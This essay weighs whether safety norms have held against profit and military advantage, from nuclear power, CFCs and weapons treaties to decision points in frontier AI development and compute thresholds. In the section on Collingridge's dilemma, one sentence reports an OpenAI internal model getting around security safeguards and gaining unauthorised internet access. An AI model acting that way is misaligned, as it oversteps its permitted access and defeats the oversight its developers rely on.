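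American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. AI Impacts, with good evidence, blames increasingly strict safety rules, especially changes that regulators made during construction. In 1971 a court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to assess the environmental effects of new plants, and Reason's *How We Screwed Up Nuclear Power* recounts that the commission stopped issuing licences for 18 months while it wrote new rules. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes the politics behind the stricter rules. The utilities, the commission and a friendly committee of Congress ran nuclear policy together until the 1970s, when new civic groups and ambitious politicians broke up the arrangement. Winner would have recognised the earlier commission as a captured agency.

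Other causes also raised costs. The 1960s are a misleading baseline, because manufacturers sold some of the first large reactors at fixed prices and lost money on them. In the 1970s, inflation and interest rates rose while demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had planned. American utilities stopped ordering reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, although Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution* puts most of the blame on the rules that followed the accident.

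*Impacts of the Changing Regulatory Landscape on the New Nuclear* (2022) calls regulation a major cause of the gap between the United States and other countries, but also lists the lack of standard designs, uneven local support and builders' loss of experience. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues that people exaggerate the importance of standard designs. France built standard reactors under a national plan that protesters could not stop, and its costs also rose, but much more slowly. This suggests that part of the American increase would have happened anyway, and that something about American rules or politics made it much worse. Benson (2019), in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, found that the economics of nuclear plants depend on how much authority local governments have, but so do those of coal and hydroelectric plants.

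Later subsidies did not bring the old prices back. According to the think tank AIER (2026), Congress's 2005 subsidies led to four new reactors. Their builders abandoned two during construction and finished the others in 2023 and 2024, years late and far over budget. Inexperienced builders and suppliers caused some of the delays and extra cost. But the industry had lost its experience during three decades of building almost nothing, so some of that cost is also a delayed effect of the norm. Regulation probably explains a large part of the ninefold increase, but nobody has shown that it explains all of it. *Forgone benefits of disruption to nuclear power since late-1960's* (2017) goes further and assumes that reactors would have kept getting cheaper if the public had kept supporting them, which no historical evidence can confirm.

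Germany is a clearer case of restraint because its reactors were already running. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government decided to close them all, and the last ones shut in April 2023. AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing the first half added $1.6 billion a year to operating costs and caused 1,100 early deaths a year, while the reduced risk of accidents and waste was worth only $0.2 billion. The utilities lost income they would certainly have earned, and the government later agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion in compensation. Whether or not the decision was wise, voters' fear of accidents overcame a large and immediate commercial interest.

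### Replacing the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were also profitable before anyone tried to restrict them. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. They later tightened it, which ended nearly all production in industrial countries by 1996 and in developing countries by 2010.

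Substitutes made it much easier to restrict CFCs, but DuPont's search for them depended on the prospect of regulation. DuPont, the largest producer, cut back its search around 1980, when new U.S. rules seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when an international agreement seemed close. The substitutes cost more than CFCs, so few customers would have bought them without a ban. DuPont had resisted U.S.-only limits because foreign rivals would have taken its customers, but once every producer faced the same limit, it could hope to earn more from the substitutes than from CFCs.

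The Montreal Protocol penalized countries that stayed out by requiring members to stop buying CFCs, and later many products containing them, from non-members. A country that stayed out to profit from others' restraint would therefore have lost most of its export market. Richer members paid developing countries to switch, and every country in the United Nations eventually ratified the treaty. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities took action. The norm lasted because breaking it brought only a small advantage and scientists could detect large violations by measuring the air.

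### How strong was the temptation?

Korzekwa calls uncertainty about who could capture the value "the biggest reason for doubt" about the three AI Impacts studies. The doubt is justified for geoengineering, where one large country's gain is between a hundredth and a thousandth of the world's. It also weakens the covid vaccine case, at least for the manufacturers. The trillions in these estimates measure what people lost through restraint, which matters for judging whether the norm was wise, but they greatly overstate the competitive pressure the norm had to withstand.

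Still, a few billion dollars would tempt most companies, and governments sometimes pursue benefits that no firm could sell. The German utilities, the CFC makers and the insulin laboratories also stood to profit. In Germany and under the Montreal Protocol, governments imposed the norm by law, and customers could buy something else. In the insulin race, the NIH could not bind companies, and the norm affected the method but did not stop the product. None of these civilian cases shows a norm without legal force holding for decades when one company could quickly make a large profit from a product that had no substitute.

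| Technology | What was at stake | Who could capture it | Substitutes | Who enforced the norm | How long it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | New drugs, such as human insulin | Biotechnology firms, from about 1976 | Artificial genes | Colleagues, then the NIH and some cities | Moratorium for seven months; strict rules until about 1980 |
| Human cloning | A small fertility market | Clinics | Donated eggs and sperm | National laws and the medical profession | Since 1997 |
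| Heritable gene editing | Prevention of inherited disease | Clinics and start-ups | Embryo testing | Courts, legislatures and scientists | Broken in 2018; under new pressure since 2025 |
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide | Large countries, about $10 billion a year each | Emission cuts and flood defences | Climate scientists, funders and campaigners | On research, until 2006; on large-scale use, at least until the end of 2025 |
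| Nuclear power | Up to $16 billion a year in the United States; at least $1.6 billion in Germany | Utilities and their customers | Coal, gas and renewables | Regulators, courts and voters | Few new American reactors since the late 1970s; German closures from 2011 |
| Covid challenge trials | Possibly trillions of dollars | Governments; manufacturers for a small share | Ordinary trials | Ethics boards and drug regulators | About a year |
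| CFCs | An established chemical business | Chemical companies | Costlier replacement chemicals | Governments, through production limits and trade bans | Since 1987, with some violations |

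## When have norms held against military advantage?

The German utilities received compensation for their closed reactors, but nobody compensates a state that gives up a weapon and then loses a war. States have still gone without some weapons they could have had. How well a norm holds depends partly on whether it forbids developing, possessing or using a weapon. Outsiders can usually see when an army uses a weapon, but a state can hide a stockpile in a guarded building, and early development can look like civilian research. A state also gives up less under a norm against use, because it can keep the weapon in case an enemy breaks the norm first. Nine states possess nuclear weapons, for example, but no state has used one in war since 1945.

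Treaties forbid different combinations of these steps, and they bind only the states that have joined.

| Weapon | Development | Possession | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Ban (1972 convention) | Ban (1972 convention) | Ban (1925 Geneva Protocol) |
| Nuclear weapons | Ban on manufacture for all but five members (1968 treaty) | Ban for all but the same five | No ban that any nuclear-armed state accepts |
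| Blinding lasers | No ban | No ban, but members may not transfer them | Ban (1995 protocol) |
| Anti-personnel mines | Ban (1997 treaty) | Ban (1997 treaty) | Ban (1997 treaty) |
| Autonomous weapons | No specific ban | No specific ban | No specific ban |

### Atomic scientists who tried to hold back

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany, tried to limit nuclear weapons before anyone knew how to build them. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms. If each atom released two or more neutrons as it split, those neutrons could split further atoms, and the reaction might grow into an explosion. In February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose team was looking for such neutrons, and suggested that physicists keep positive results out of the journals. In March, Szilard ran an experiment in New York and found about two neutrons per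 split atom. He and a reluctant Enrico Fermi asked a journal to delay publishing their papers.

Joliot-Curie's team published anyway. Joliot-Curie told Szilard that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because American newspapers had already heard of similar work. On 22 April the Paris team estimated in *Nature* that each split atom released about 3.5 neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). Two days later, two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German war ministry about the possibility of a new explosive. Szilard's plan failed because it needed every capable laboratory to agree, and the Paris team refused.

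He had more success in 1940, when Germany was at war with Britain and France. He persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a paper suggesting uranium could be turned into a new element suitable for a bomb, and Fermi's group did not publish its measurement of how few neutrons pure graphite absorbs. That summer American journals began sending papers on uranium to a committee, which asked authors to withhold anything sensitive. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite and concluded it absorbed too many neutrons for use in a reactor, probably because his sample was impure. The Germans relied on scarce heavy water instead. Fermi's figure might have alerted them to the mistake, although historians disagree about how much this mattered, since German officials also thought very pure graphite would cost too much.

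Secrecy could also alert rivals to the research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing, guessed the reason, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

Szilard never meant to prevent the bomb altogether. In August 1939 he helped draft the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. Fear of Germany made physicists willing to give up publishing, a real sacrifice in their profession, but it also made them willing to build the bomb.

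Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos early in 1944 because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using a German one. By the end of the year he had learned that the Germans had given up trying to build a bomb during the war, and he left on Christmas Eve. He is the only scientist known to have quit Los Alamos for that reason. Security officers suspected him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going, so his example could not persuade anyone else to leave. The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, employed more than 100,000 people and did not slow down.

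In a 1985 essay, Rotblat recalled why others had stayed on the Manhattan Project. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan, and some feared for their careers. Many had joined for the same reason he had, and when that reason disappeared they found new ones, much as Winner would have expected.

The Franck Report came later still, in June 1945, a month after Germany's surrender. Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, signed it and addressed it to the Secretary of War. They argued that the United States could not keep its monopoly for more than a few years, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, before observers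 from many countries. Four senior physicists who advised the government, among them Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, replied within days that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The officials in charge had already recommended using the bomb without warning, and they did not change their minds.

Szilard could withhold his results and Rotblat could withhold his labour, but Franck's group could only advise on a weapon that the army already owned. Scientists had more influence after the war. In 1946 their lobbying helped persuade Congress to put atomic energy under a civilian commission instead of the armed forces.

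The feared German atomic bomb did not exist. By 1942 the German army had decided that a weapon would take too long to build, and the physicists carried on with a small reactor project. After the war, some of them suggested that they had held back on principle. British officers had secretly recorded them on the day they heard about Hiroshima, while they were held at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker said that they had failed because none of them had really wanted to succeed. Otto Hahn, one of the discoverers of fission, said he did not believe it, and most historians agree with Hahn.

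### Biological weapons and the convention that the Soviet Union broke

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, and over the next few years the United States destroyed its stockpile. He kept only research on defence, such as vaccines. The biologist Matthew Meselson had argued to officials that the country gained nothing from proving that germs could be cheap weapons of mass destruction, since poorer states would benefit most. The armed forces already had nuclear weapons, and Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that he would use them if anyone attacked with germs. Nixon also faced public pressure. In 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army testing ground in Utah, apparently from nerve gas, and protesters were condemning the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

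During the 1960s the American military sprayed germs over the Pacific in large trials, with caged animals as targets, and the results suggested that a few aircraft could infect people over a very wide area. But germs take days to act, depend on the weather and may spread to the attacker's own side, and a commander with nuclear weapons had little need for biological ones.

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, forbids members to develop, produce or keep biological weapons. It provides for no inspections. A state that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government helped to write the convention and signed it, then greatly expanded its own programme. Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation set up in the early 1970s, did much of the work. The whole programme eventually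 employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use in war.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a leak from the plant but could not prove it, and even Meselson found the official story plausible for years. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992, and Meselson's team then showed that the victims had been living or working downwind of the plant.

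According to defectors, many of the people involved assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have reassured them, but would have been hard to carry out because a vaccine factory and an anthrax factory use much the same equipment. Members spent years negotiating an inspection system until the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

The norm against biological weapons failed to stop the Soviet Union from developing and possessing them, although neither superpower is known to have used them in war. The norm did lead the Soviet Union to deny having the weapons, which meant it could not threaten anyone with them and lost much of their value as a deterrent. But the secrecy also protected the programme and kept other governments from responding to it for nearly two decades.

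### Why did most nuclear weapons programmes end?

In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Maas reports in Verfassungsblog that states undertook or considered some 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. If that count includes the nine states that have nuclear weapons today, 71 to 76 percent of the programmes ended without a lasting arsenal. The count includes programmes that governments only considered, so it overstates how many states came close to a bomb.

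Nuclear weapons are clearly useful, but a state whose ally has them can enjoy some of the protection without building its own. South Korea began a secret nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of its troops. When American officials found out, they pressed France not to sell South Korea a plant for extracting plutonium and warned that the whole alliance was at risk. South Korea gave way. Taiwan stopped twice under similar pressure, the second time in 1988, after one of its leading nuclear engineers had spied for the Americans and fled to the United States. In both cases the United States offered protection and threatened to withdraw it, which made a bomb less necessary and riskier to pursue.

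Inspections help with a different problem, the fear that a rival is secretly going ahead. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, requires members without the bomb to let the International Atomic Energy Agency account for their nuclear material. Argentina and Brazil, which had both run suspicious programmes, went further in 1991 and set up a joint agency to inspect each other. Each had more to gain from reassurance than from an arms race. Iraq joined the treaty but cheated, and inspectors discovered the scale of its programme only after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. In 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

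South Africa is the only state that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up, but safety norms explain little of that decision. By the time it dismantled its six bombs, around 1990, Cuban troops were leaving nearby Angola and the Cold War was ending. The white government was also preparing for negotiations that might hand power, and the bombs, to its opponents.

Sweden is a better case. It had the uranium, reactors and engineers for a nuclear weapons programme, faced the Soviet Union across the Baltic, and belonged to no alliance. In the 1950s its military commander wanted nuclear weapons, and much of the public agreed. The women's organisation of the governing Social Democratic party campaigned against them, and the party split. The government postponed its decision while research continued. By the 1960s the generals had realised that a bomb would take money they wanted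 for aircraft, and many planners privately expected American help in a war. Sweden signed the non-proliferation treaty in 1968. The campaign helped defeat the project by delaying the decision long enough for these other reasons against a bomb to emerge.

Security threats are now testing this restraint. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 Soviet strategic warheads on its territory, although Moscow kept the codes needed to launch them. Ukraine gave them up in return for assurances, signed in Budapest in 1994, that Russia, Britain and the United States would respect its borders. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. In South Korea, which relies on an American promise to defend it, roughly seven in ten people now say in polls that they want their country to have its own nuclear weapons.

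### Blinding lasers

By the early 1990s several armies could build a portable laser that permanently blinded soldiers from a distance. A Chinese company was offering one for sale in 1995, and the US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could damage enemy sights and the eyes of soldiers looking through them. The International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned for a ban, arguing that blinding people for life was needlessly cruel.

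In October 1995 governments added a protocol on blinding lasers to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and incendiary bombs. The protocol bans using or transferring lasers designed to blind unaided eyes permanently, but not developing or keeping them. It also allows lasers for measuring distance or disabling equipment, even if they sometimes blind people by accident. The Pentagon had announced a policy against blinding lasers in September, and it cancelled its rifle-mounted system in October. No army is known to have used blinding lasers widely since.

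The ban on blinding lasers deprived armies of fairly little, since a soldier who can aim a laser at a face can usually aim a bullet at it, and dazzling lasers can confuse an enemy temporarily. But the American army had a funded programme, which it lost within weeks of the policy change, just as diplomats were agreeing on the ban. This timing suggests that the programme did not end simply because the weapon was useless.

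### Why have states left the landmine treaty?

The 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines forbids members to use, make, stockpile or transfer mines that explode when a person steps on or near them. These mines remain in the ground after a war, and civilians make up most of the recorded casualties. Members have destroyed more than 55 million of these mines. Russia, China and the United States never joined.

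Five states near Russia left the mine ban treaty, which bound them but not Russia. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving. They said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed to be free to choose any weapons that might help defend the alliance's eastern border. Finland followed in April. Its prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said that the country faced no immediate military threat but needed to prepare for a more dangerous future. President Alexander Stubb said that Russia was outside the treaty and used mines ruthlessly. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February.

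Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a member that gives notice during a war remains bound until the war ends. In July 2025 its government declared it was suspending the treaty instead, arguing that Russia's massive use of mines gave Russia an unfair advantage. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several members objected.

These governments did not say they had changed their minds about what mines do to civilians, and the four that acted together promised to keep following humanitarian law and protecting civilians. But they now expected holding back to be more dangerous. Mines also looked more useful than they had in the peaceful Europe of the 1990s, because Russian minefields had helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023.

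Norway also shares a border with Russia, but it stayed in the Mine Ban Treaty when Finland decided to leave. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, regretted Finland's decision and warned that weakening the stigma against mines would make it easier for armies elsewhere to use them again. Norway's choice suggests that a threat does not automatically end a norm. But Norway's border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, while Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres long, so Norway was giving up less by forgoing mines.

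Most of the treaty's more than 160 members have stayed, and past compliance makes it harder for the departing states to use mines again. Finland had destroyed about a million mines by 2015 and must now buy or make new ones.

### Talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014, and a group of government experts has met on them since 2017. In its December 2025 draft, the group described such a weapon as one that can find, choose and attack a target without a human operator taking part in those steps, even if a person specified the type of target beforehand (CCW GGE, 2025). This description would cover a drone that searches an area for anything resembling a tank and attacks it, but not a drone that a pilot steers onto a tank.

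The experts' task was to formulate by consensus the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), so they could write rules without deciding whether those rules would be binding. They met formally for 30 days over three years and adopted a report on 4 September 2026. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week. According to a computer-generated transcript of that meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), he said the agreed text requires human judgement and control, and includes measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life and provisions on responsibility when something goes wrong.

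The governments at the same meeting had agreed on little. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. He wanted negotiations on a binding protocol. Russia's delegate saw no convincing reason for new restrictions, said that autonomous weapons could make it easier to comply with humanitarian law, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey accepted the text as a technical reference but did not concede that it reflected settled law. Turkey also interpreted one paragraph as allowing weapons to act on their own within limits a person has authorised beforehand.

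The CCW's members held their review conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, opened it by calling for "clear prohibitions and restrictions" in a binding agreement. He had wanted governments to conclude one by the end of the year. About 100 states supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a decision. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and negotiators argued over a few words until after four in the morning.

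UN states agreed to draw up an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) explains that the experts may recommend what legal force it should have, including making it a binding protocol, but have no mandate to negotiate a treaty. The conference's president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, said that members would write the instrument first and then decide whether to make it a treaty. Head Topics' *UN states agree to develop rules on lethal autonomous weapons* also quotes Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that some countries have the power and some have the majority.

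In October, 163 states supported a UN General Assembly committee's call to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons. Some observers therefore suggest moving negotiations outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Supporters of a landmine ban did this in 1996, after CCW members had agreed only to restrict mines, and they had a treaty within about a year because they went ahead without the largest military powers. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way could stigmatize the weapons, but it would not bind the states building most of them.

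Militaries also have a stronger incentive to use autonomous weapons than they had to use blinding lasers. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, and a drone that can finish an attack without its pilot is much harder to stop. Activists say armies in a few places have already used weapons that choose their own targets but have not yet adopted them widely, according to Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026). Compliance would be difficult to check even on the battlefield, because a drone that needs a person's approval to attack may differ only in its software from one that doesn't.

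### Did the norms hold, or were the weapons of little use?

A sceptic can explain most of these successes by saying that states gave up weapons they did not much want, and in some cases this is clearly right. Maas's list in Verfassungsblog includes "death dust", radioactive material meant to make land uninhabitable. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned it, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty failed. Radioactive dust is dangerous to handle and slow to act, and any state able to make much of it could build a nuclear bomb instead.

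Maas attributes American decisions to abandon two other weapons to concern about risk and treaty commitments, but governments later pursued similar weapons. One was a cruise missile driven by a nuclear reactor, which would have scattered radioactive material along its path. The United States cancelled it in 1964, when ballistic missiles could already do the job faster. Russia later developed its own nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik, and claimed a successful long flight in October 2025. The other was Brilliant Pebbles, a plan to shoot down missiles from orbit. In 2002 the United States left the treaty that forbade such defences, and in 2025 it announced a new system with interceptors in space.

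Telling the two explanations apart requires a case in which a state refused a weapon its military planners wanted. The American renunciation of biological weapons doesn't qualify, because the norm and the military argument both favoured giving them up. The Soviet programme is more informative. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear warheads but still spent heavily on biological weapons at the risk of a scandal, so their uselessness cannot have been obvious to everyone. That counts against the sceptic's explanation, but the treaty's failure to stop the programme also counts against the claim that norms restrain states that can cheat undetected.

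The landmine withdrawals support the sceptical view that norms give way under military pressure. The treaty's text hadn't changed, but the threat and the value of mines were both seen to have risen, and the most exposed members left. If conviction had been their main reason for keeping to the ban, they would have stayed at least until they were attacked. Blinding lasers are the clearest evidence for norms, because the weapon worked and an army was about to buy it, but dropped the purchase when the ban came. This case shows that a norm can hold against a modest military advantage, but Ellul's critics need to show that norms can hold against larger ones.

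The nuclear cases involve a much larger military advantage. South Korea and Taiwan held back from building nuclear weapons because a powerful ally pressed them to, not out of conscience or lack of interest. In Sweden, domestic opposition mattered, but so did cost and hopes of American help. The norm against using nuclear weapons is harder to dismiss. Fear of retaliation explains why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other, but it explains less about Vietnam, where the United States accepted defeat by an enemy with no nuclear weapons. American officials worried about how the world would react, but also about the Soviet Union and China. Scientists who studied the question for the Pentagon in 1966 concluded that nuclear weapons would bring little military benefit against troops scattered in jungle.

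The two explanations also overlap, because a norm can make a weapon less useful. An army benefits less from a weapon it cannot train with openly, buy from allies or station on their territory, so its generals may reject the weapon for purely practical reasons. Because of a treaty, Finland's generals in 2024 had no mines, no recent practice in laying them and no domestic factory to supply them.

Autonomous weapons will be a stricter test of norms than blinding lasers, since armies at war already want them and have no good substitute when radio links fail. A binding protocol by the end of 2028 would be weak evidence that norms can hold against military advantage if Russia and the United States stayed outside it, or if it allowed everything their armies were already doing. It would be much stronger evidence if either country accepted a limit that took a working weapon out of service.

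## Where are the decision points in AI research, and who controls them?

More than a hundred governments have a say in the talks on autonomous weapons. By contrast, perhaps a dozen companies, nearly all American or Chinese, can build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models at the time. Each model passes several decision points on its way into use, where a known person or body can approve, change or refuse the next step.

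### From funding to use

Investors and cloud companies make the first decision about a frontier model when they choose whether to pay for a data centre, often a year or more before anyone trains a model in it. They depend on a few companies for chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. TSMC or ASML could hold up every leading developer for a time, and governments already restrict some exports. But nobody at this stage knows what the models will be able to do.

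The company's leaders then decide whether to start a large training run, the computation that produces the model. In the main stage, pretraining, the computer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the model gets better at predicting enormous amounts of text and other data. Pretraining can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Smaller runs let the leaders estimate how well the model will predict text, but not which skills it will have. The leaders can stop a run at any time and lose only the computation already done.

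After pretraining, research teams choose the tasks on which to train the model further, such as programming problems that a computer can mark. They make thousands of these small decisions, which together affect whether the model becomes good at, say, breaking into other computers. Researchers see the results quickly and can return to a saved earlier version, but outsiders see almost none of this.

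Staff usually start using a new model in their own work before the public can. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, is trying out a 14-day wait at this point, during which it will not use a model that advances the frontier for research on making later models more capable. Staff keep whatever a model helped them discover, even if they later stop using it.

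Public release is the most formal decision. By then the company has test results and usually a written safety policy to compare them with. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. A company that runs a model on its own computers can still withdraw it after release. It cannot withdraw an open-weight model, because anyone who has downloaded the published weights can keep running it and can also train away its safeguards.

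A developer and a defence ministry must both agree to a military sale. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai writes that Anthropic moved into American defence work early and used its red lines on military use to build a reputation for responsibility. The public rarely sees such contracts in full.

The third column of the table lists who would have to hold back for a step not to happen anywhere.

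| Decision point | Who decides | Who would have to hold back | What they know | Can outsiders see it? | Can they reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding and chips | Investors, cloud companies, suppliers, export authorities | One or two key suppliers, for a time | Almost nothing about the model | Mostly, from buildings and large purchases | Partly: chips have other uses |
| Start of a large training run | Company leaders | About a dozen developers | Likely general performance, not particular skills | Rarely | Yes, at the cost of the computation so far |
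| Choice of training tasks | Research teams | Every developer, and anyone who retrains an open-weight model | Test results during training | Almost never | Yes, from a saved version |
| Internal use | Company leaders and research managers | About a dozen developers | Early test results | Rarely | Use can stop, but discoveries remain |
| Public release | Company leaders, sometimes after outside tests | About a dozen developers | Fuller test results, but not what millions of users will try | Yes | Partly: the company can withdraw the model |
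| Publication of weights | Company leaders | Every developer with a comparable model | The same, but not how others will alter the model | Yes | No |
| Military sale | A developer and a defence ministry | Every developer with a suitable model, including open-weight ones | The contract, but little about later use | Often not | The contract can end, but not the effects of past use |

### Why a few large developers might be easy to steer

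*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that reliance on huge pretraining runs let regulators see who was building the most capable models and deal with a few big companies without burdening ordinary users. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) reports that by April 2025 developers had released only two models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, and about 30 trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup>.

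Nuclear power and civil aviation have good safety records, which *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes partly to the small number of reactors, the standard designs of aircraft and the competence of the organisations that run them. Nobody could calculate the chance of a rare disaster with much confidence, so engineers added several layers of protection. The same article finds that societies have controlled risky research fairly well when the researchers form a small, closely connected group. Its examples include recombinant DNA and an American moratorium on funding experiments that might make lethal influenza viruses spread more easily between mammals. Frontier AI researchers are also a fairly small group, but their employers pay for most of the work, so no public funder can attach conditions to it as the NIH did.

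These researchers are also hard to replace, which gives them influence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Amodei on how this works in recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates praise the practice because they want the job.

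Staff can even overrule the people formally in charge. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within a week. They were defending him rather than a safety norm, but staff could make a similar threat over a training run.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge's dilemma is that people can easily change a technology only before they know its harms. The dilemma is about evidence as much as power. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes Collingridge as saying that people at first know too little about a technology's harms "to warrant controlling its development".

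A company that cancels a frontier model's training run disappoints no customers, but it can't point to any harm the model would have done. Two years after release, there may be plenty of evidence of harm, but by then other businesses have built the model into their products. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely.

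The dilemma is milder for AI than for a technology that arrives only once, because developers release a new model every few months and can learn from the last one. They can also test each model between training and deployment, when they know a good deal about it and nobody depends on it yet. This makes it the most promising stage at which to apply a safety norm. But by then the company has spent most of the money and wants a return. Some dangers can also arise before anyone approves deployment. A thief can steal the weights, and Business Standard reports that one of OpenAI's internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

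Collingridge recommended keeping several options open and relying on many small units, because a society finds it hard to give up a few large, expensive ones. Regulators can watch a few giant AI data centres more easily than many small ones, but a country whose hospitals and banks all depend on two AI suppliers will hesitate to shut either down.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* doubts that the dilemma is universal. If a new machine harms people in a familiar way, for example by giving off smoke, regulators know from the start what to look for. A model that helps criminals break into computers is a fairly familiar kind of danger, unlike one that resists its developers' control. The article also calls AI a weakly defined technology, meaning that the name covers so many activities that a rule can easily restrict the wrong ones. Rules based on the amount of computation are partly meant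 to avoid this problem.

### What does a compute threshold catch?

A compute threshold covers any model trained with more than a set number of operations, such as 10<sup>26</sup>. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presents such thresholds mainly as a first filter for finding models that need closer examination, because better data and designs can make a model more capable without extra computation.

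Those improvements have been rapid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of two to six each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the figure at about six, but with a range from one (no improvement) to 50. They had enough data on only three families of models, all versions of Meta's Llama.

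Suppose a government sets a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations because it has begun to worry about models trained with that much computation. If the computation needed to match those models falls by two-thirds each year, then after three years developers can match them with 10<sup>26</sup> / 3<sup>3</sup>, or about 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is far below the threshold. If it falls by five-sixths each year, they need only 10<sup>26</sup> / 6<sup>3</sup>, or about 4.6 × 10<sup>23</sup>.

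Chips also become cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate that a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year as it did the year before. If the original run cost $100 million, matching it three years later would therefore cost about $1.7 million at the threefold rate and about $210,000 at the sixfold rate.

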